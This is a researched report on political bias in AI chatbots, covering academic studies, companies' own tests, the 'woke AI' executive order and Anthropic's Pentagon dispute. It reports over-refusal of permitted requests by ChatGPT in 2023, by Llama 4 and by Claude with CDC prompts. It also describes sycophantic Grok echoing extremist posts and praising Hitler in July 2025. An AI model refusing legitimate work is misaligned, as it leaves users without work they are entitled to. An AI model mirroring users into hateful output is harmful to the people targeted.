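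That is a serious problem for assigning a chatbot a fixed political position. It is less of an answer to the conservatives' complaint, because most users do not state their party before asking a question. When Törnberg and Schimmel presented the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers hardly changed. They also found that the Political Compass has 36 right-leaning statements and only 20 left-leaning ones, so a model that tended to agree with everything would score on the right, but the models scored on the left.

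### Chatbots beside American voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from New York University Abu Dhabi, compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. For the comparison with voters, the researchers asked the models to answer 46 policy questions as a US voter would. The questions came from a national survey of 60,000 people. Every model placed on the voters' scale fell on the Democratic side. The most liberal models, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat, while the most conservative, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, were close to the average weak Democrat.

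The models looked more moderate in other comparisons. Compared with members of Congress, they were near the middle on the main partisan divide but liberal on a second dimension that political scientists associate with civil rights. Their answers on court cases matched those of Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because so many cases are decided almost unanimously.

Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instructions to see whether the models' answers changed, and scored the agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Among the 33 models that answered at least half of the questions under every wording, the average score was about 0.7, even when the researchers dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter. Several other models stopped taking positions when told to answer as a language model.

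They also measured whether each model's opinions belonged together politically, by coding every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1 and taking the variance. If *m* is the average of the answers, the variance is

$$1 - m^2$$

which is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. The median voter scored 0.79, which corresponds to taking one side on about 73% of the questions. The models averaged 0.60, or about 82%, almost the same as strong partisans. Even so, the lean varied by subject. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats, while on guns, immigration and taxes most fell between the two parties.

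The researchers put questions from 1,019 political conversations in a collection of real ChatGPT use to five newer models, to address the objection that nobody talks to a chatbot in survey questions. Three other language models judged whether each answer was liberal, conservative or neutral, without being told which model had written it. The results below cover the 883 conversations for which all three gave usable verdicts.

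| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's original answers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 |

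The top row comes closest to testing the 2023 complaint directly, because some of its answers came from the GPT-3.5 versions OpenAI released that March and June. The March version gave liberal answers 16.8% of the time and conservative ones 8.2%. So ChatGPT did lean left in ordinary use, but most of its answers to political questions were neutral. Pairs of judges agreed only moderately (0.38 on the same scale as before), and the users were an odd sample, with 66 of their prompts asking for alternate histories about the Nazis. The table also shows that survey scores can be a poor guide to how models answer in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the least liberal models on the voter survey, but in conversation it leaned further left than the old ChatGPT.

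### Where the slant enters

Aldahoul and colleagues also compared three families of models, Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, before and after fine-tuning. On their scale for the 2022 survey, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. Before fine-tuning, Falcon and Qwen scored close to voters who identify with neither party, and Llama scored −1.73. After fine-tuning, all three scored around −2.75, a leftward shift of 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. The shifts were similar on the 2024 survey.

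A model's central score doesn't necessarily mean that its answers are moderate. Before fine-tuning, the models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. The researchers had to drop a fourth model because it always picked the first option, but the other three mostly gave the same answers when the order of the options changed, so they were not simply guessing.

None of these is an OpenAI model, so applying the findings to ChatGPT relies on analogy. If the analogy holds, Motherboard was right to look at what companies did after pretraining, and Luccioni's remark about parroting training data explains little of the slant. The findings would also count against Rozado's suggestion that the slant might come from the news organisations and universities whose text makes up much of the training data.

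The evidence gives less support to the rest of Motherboard's explanation. If companies had moved the models left only by restraining prejudice, the lean should be strongest on subjects such as race and gender. The comparison with Congress partly supports that, but the voter survey also found strong leans on healthcare and government spending, which have little to do with prejudice. Raters may have preferred answers that sounded liberal, or companies may have rewarded a caring tone that tends to go with liberal policies. Nobody has established which of these explanations account for ChatGPT's lean.

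### What readers of both parties see

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked Americans to judge the political slant of chatbots' answers. They put questions on 30 topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people then compared pairs of anonymous answers, making 180,126 evaluations in total. Members of both parties thought nearly all of the models favoured Democratic views.

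According to Stanford's account of the study, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, both groups saw nearly all of the answers as left-leaning. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which on average they could not tell from neutral. When the models were told to be neutral, readers found the answers less biased and trusted them more.

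Democrats noticed the slant too, which makes the finding more credible because they had little reason to invent it. But Hall concedes that perception is an imperfect measure, since people can see a correct answer as partisan or a wrong one as neutral. That problem is smaller in this study, which asked mostly about conflicts of values, such as whether to keep the death penalty.

Musk's xAI was the company with the second-strongest perceived left-wing slant. Other tests put its chatbot, Grok, further to the right than its rivals but seldom on the right overall. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reported that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Aldahoul and colleagues found Grok models the most conservative on average in their voter survey, though still on the Democratic side.

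*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased* (Schaul, 2026), a Washington Post article from June 2026, reported similar results after putting political questions to newer models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. According to AInauten's summary of the article, which has the same title, GPT-5.5 gave only left-wing arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-wing arguments in one answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-wing side in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok 4.3 gave more right-wing answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-wing answers than right-wing ones. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, made left-wing arguments twelve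 times as often as right-wing ones.

Schaul limited the models to 30 words per answer, which makes it hard to present two sides and probably makes the models look more slanted than they do in the longer answers users see. But Gemini presented two sides within the limit, so the limit cannot fully explain GPT-5.5's result.

### The companies' own tests

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company described a test of about 500 questions. It covered 100 topics, with five versions of each question that ran from an angry liberal one to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own, for five faults:

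- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower. Unjustified refusals, which had annoyed Hochman, were rare by then. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative questions did.

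OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, however, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that a tenth of the political answers were biased. The overall score adds up faults in either direction, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT leans left.

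Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested models with paired requests, much as Hochman had. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for stories, essays and jokes from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%.

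Anthropic's test compared many pairs of answers, unlike the 2023 screenshots, but the company was grading its own product. It ran its Claude models with their standing instructions, which tell them to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic checked Claude's grading against GPT-5's, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise had agreed only 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked.

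A chatbot can also treat opposing requests equally and still lean to one side in its own answers. It might write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax, but favour the tax when a user asks an open question. That may be why most models did well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Post's.

### Persuasion and warnings

Rozado had feared that slanted chatbots would manipulate their users. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this on 1,523 Americans, who discussed policy proposals with a chatbot for three minutes and then said whether they supported them. The researchers chose models that leaned one way on the subject, and told some to argue for a side and others only to stay on topic. Across all conversations, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's side. The models told to argue were 10.6 points more persuasive than the others, which had no detectable influence. A chatbot's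 natural slant therefore seems to have little effect in one short conversation, though the experiment did not test the effect of years of use.

An accusation of bias can itself make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one belief with GPT-4.1, which had been told to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

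Before the conversation, one group read nothing and a second read a general caution that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A fourth read the same warning along with facts about OpenAI's Sam Altman. Republicans in this group read that he had donated to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both also saw a photograph of him beside a politician from the party they opposed.

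With no warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, so the warnings made the chatbot 23% and 28% less persuasive. The general caution made no detectable difference. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned their belief completely, compared with 22.1% after the longer warning. People who had read the longer warning also wrote more and argued back more.

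Before any warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, as one might expect after three years of complaints. But the warnings worked on both parties, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats, even though they described the same chatbot as left-wing to one group and right-wing to the other.

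## Who decides a chatbot's values: companies, users and governments, 2023 to 2026

On 16 February 2023, ten days after Musk called the slur hypothetical "Concerning", OpenAI wrote that many complaints about biased or offensive answers were valid and had exposed real limitations in ChatGPT. It also published part of its guidelines for raters, so outsiders could compare what the company had asked for with what the chatbot did.

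### The rules OpenAI gave its raters

OpenAI's guidelines had a section on "culture war" topics, including abortion, homosexuality and transgender rights. Kopytoff (2023) reported in the Fortune article *‘I can’t answer that’* that ChatGPT was to offer other people's viewpoints on such topics and not judge one group as good or bad. It could argue for a position if a user asked. OpenAI's example was an argument for using more fossil fuels, which ChatGPT should write "without qualifiers", according to The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*. The exceptions were causes such as genocide and terrorist attacks, which ChatGPT should not argue for in its own voice, though it could describe historical figures' arguments for them. Under a separate rule, it was to decline content that promoted hate based on a protected characteristic or glorified violence.

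By these rules, ChatGPT should have granted most of Hochman's requests. A story in which drag queen story hour is bad for children is much less extreme than an argument for genocide. ChatGPT had also refused to argue for fossil fuels, the example used in the guidelines. The guidelines dated from July 2022, and OpenAI updated them in December, after the launch. Either the example was in the original and fine-tuning had failed to teach ChatGPT the rule, or OpenAI added it in December and was already trying to correct the chatbot. Neither possibility suggests that OpenAI had told its raters to refuse conservative arguments.

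The rules still allowed for a slant, because a rater could treat a story hostile to drag queens either as a culture-war argument or as hate. OpenAI mostly gave raters broad categories and left such cases to their judgment. It met with them weekly to answer questions but did not publish its answers. It acknowledged that the raters' backgrounds might be a source of bias and promised to share aggregated demographic information about them.

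OpenAI made its largest concession on who should set ChatGPT's limits. It wrote that setting all of them by itself would fail its charter's commitment to "avoid undue concentration of power". It wanted people to make many of these decisions collectively, and said it was piloting ways to gather public input and exploring outside audits. When Albert asked a month later why OpenAI got to determine what its model could say, the company had already agreed that it should not decide alone, but it had not given anyone else a vote.

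OpenAI's published rules have since grown. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* describes an update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, that allowed ChatGPT to discuss more controversial topics in the name of "intellectual freedom". A rulebook of that length meets much of Albert's demand for specifics. OpenAI still writes the rules, but a user who gets a refusal can now check whether OpenAI intended it, which Hochman could not do in January 2023.

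### Customisation and Grok

In February 2023, OpenAI also proposed giving users more control. It was developing an upgrade that would let them customise ChatGPT's behaviour within limits set by society, even to produce answers that OpenAI might strongly disagree with. The company saw a risk that a fully customisable chatbot could become sycophantic and amplify its users' existing beliefs.

OpenAI eventually described a more modest version in *Intellectual freedom by design*. Objectivity is the default, and users can adjust the tone, add instructions or say how responses should sound, but OpenAI says these controls do not change the facts. The complaints of 2023 were largely about values, however, and a promise about facts does not settle whether conservative users can have a chatbot that reflects their values. Törnberg and Schimmel's tests suggest that chatbots may already be adapting the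 politics of their answers without anyone choosing a setting.

Musk's company xAI released Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to the chatbots he considered woke, so that people who disliked one company's values could switch to another's. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had warned that year about chatbots split by political camp. Grok still leaned left in the Washington Post's 2026 test, so the split has so far been smaller than the marketing implied. An attempt to make Grok less politically correct led to its worst failure.

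In early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. It added this line to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot before any conversation. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI removed posts and deleted the line.

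Four days later xAI apologised. It blamed a change to the code around the chatbot and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The change, which was live for 16 hours, had added instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to xAI, Grok had followed these instructions at the expense of its other values, and so echoed extremist posts on X. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

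This was the company's own account, but it is plausible, because chatbots are often sycophantic and X had plenty of extremist posts to copy. It also complicates the idea that a rival chatbot gives users more say, since the only people who shaped Grok's answers that day were those who had posted in the thread and a few xAI employees, whose edit took effect at once for everyone. Musk's company had produced something very like Microsoft's Tay, on the same platform. Keyes had thought OpenAI might be trying to avoid that kind of failure.

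### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. It defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent either one, and discriminating on those grounds. The definition also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

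Trump's order gives three examples without naming any company. One model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in its images. Another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but agreed to celebrate those of other races. Hochman had used similar paired requests. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which closely resembles Sibarium's bomb scenario. Michel had dismissed such examples as anecdotes in 2023, and two and a half years later they were part of the stated grounds for federal policy.

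Agencies may buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, putting accuracy and objectivity first, and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not skew its answers towards dogmas "such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

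That last condition makes the order partly a transparency rule, since a vendor can meet it by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. This gives companies a reason to be specific about their values, as Albert had wanted OpenAI to be. The clause also covers only what developers do "intentionally". A model that picked up a slant from its raters' tastes, without the developer intending it, would comply with the clause but might still fail the broader demand for neutrality, for which the order sets no test.

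#### The guidance to agencies

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, 120 days to explain how to apply it. Its director, Russell Vought, took three weeks longer. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies on 11 December to ask every vendor for at least four things:

- its acceptable use policy
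- a summary of the model, system or training data, such as the "model cards" that developers publish
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about training, system prompts, moderation filters and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics, which was Hochman's method. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there where practicable.

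Vought's version of the neutrality principle omits "such as DEI". Read by itself, it would apply equally to right-wing and left-wing dogma, but the order's definition remains in force.

#### Arguments for and against

Trump's order says that the government should be hesitant to regulate private models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda. The best argument for the order is that taxpayers of both parties pay for a federal agency's chatbot and can fairly expect it not to favour one of them. The Stanford and Dartmouth survey strengthens this argument somewhat, because Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in most companies' models.

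But the order is not neutral. Americans disagree about how much systemic racism explains, and the government took a side by listing the concept among the distortions of AI. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* calls Trump's view the inverse of President Biden's, whose own order warned that AI could reproduce discrimination and stressed protection against it. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A vendor trying to work out what "neutral" means might reasonably give those remarks more weight than the order's text.

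The order's vagueness matters because contracts must allow an agency to drop a vendor that fails to fix a breach and to charge it for removing the model. A cautious company might make its chatbot avoid subjects such as racial inequality, perhaps for all its customers, which would put pressure on speech well beyond the government. The order doesn't require this. A company can build a separate government version, and Rozado's experiments suggest that changing a model's politics is cheap. However, Trump did invite "all American companies" to join him in rejecting Marxism in their technology.

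Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy objected instead that the rules were too weak, in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026). Hickok pointed out that vendors test their own products and often receive the complaints about them. Agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the big developers already had contracts. Hickok also argued that language models cannot determine what is true and simply reflect patterns in their training data. Like Luccioni's remark about parroting, this argument leaves out fine-tuning, but the omission does not weaken the objection to vendors checking their own products.

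Grok was Hickok's main example. Her organisation and others had told Vought's office that Grok broke the order, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its Holocaust denial talking points. Yet xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok at 42 cents per agency, and the administration kept expanding its use. One addition was GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of late March 2026, Hickok had seen none. The guidance is nearly halfway through its term and will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

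### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The administration took its harshest action over an AI company's values against Anthropic, without using the order on woke AI. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused the company of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives and trying to seize a veto over military operations. Days later, he formally designated it a supply chain risk.

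"Woke" had come to cover much more than it did in 2023. Hochman had complained about a chatbot that refused to write stories, whereas here the company had refused a contract term. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two restrictions and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The closest parallel in the case to ChatGPT's refusals came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the judge found no evidence that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

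Government lawyers nevertheless tied the contract to the model's values, arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. Two courts ruled on designations made under different laws. This account of the appeals ruling comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinions at length.

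| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law on sabotage by an "adversary" | A broader 2018 law on manipulation by "any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes, the law is aimed at covert, hostile acts | No, only what the supplier does |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has deployed it | It shapes each new version through training |
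| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The California judge treated Trump's and Hegseth's posts as evidence of retaliation. In response to the government's argument about hidden values, she reasoned that if officials feared Anthropic would secretly train its morals into Claude, a signed contract would not have reassured them. The refusal to sign therefore could not explain the punishment. She added that many suppliers could secretly add unwanted functions to their products, and that Anthropic differed only in disagreeing publicly. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

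The appeals court's majority considered Anthropic's training of Claude to be the relevant kind of control in itself. The judges had no reason to doubt that the company acted "with noble intentions", but held that intentions did not matter under the 2018 law. The fact that a deployed model stays the same did not help Anthropic's case, because the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". It would need new versions, and Anthropic would decide how to train them.

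The majority had a point that models are hard to check. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but tests can miss values that appear only in some settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave different results in surveys and in conversation. But every other supplier has the same power over its models. Grok's behaviour in July 2025 is a much more dramatic example of a company's instructions changing a chatbot overnight, and the Pentagon put Grok on GenAI.mil.

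Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" more narrowly, as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not an honest, open restriction in a contract. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading leaves a developer little room to set limits that the military dislikes, since all the major developers shape their models through training. The order on woke AI also requires them to shape their models toward neutrality.

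Some conservatives who disliked chatbots' politics did not support the Pentagon. After the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, National Review published *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The magazine, which had also published Hochman's complaints, called the designation "plain old bullying" and wrote that nobody seriously believed Anthropic might sabotage the supply chain.

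Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).
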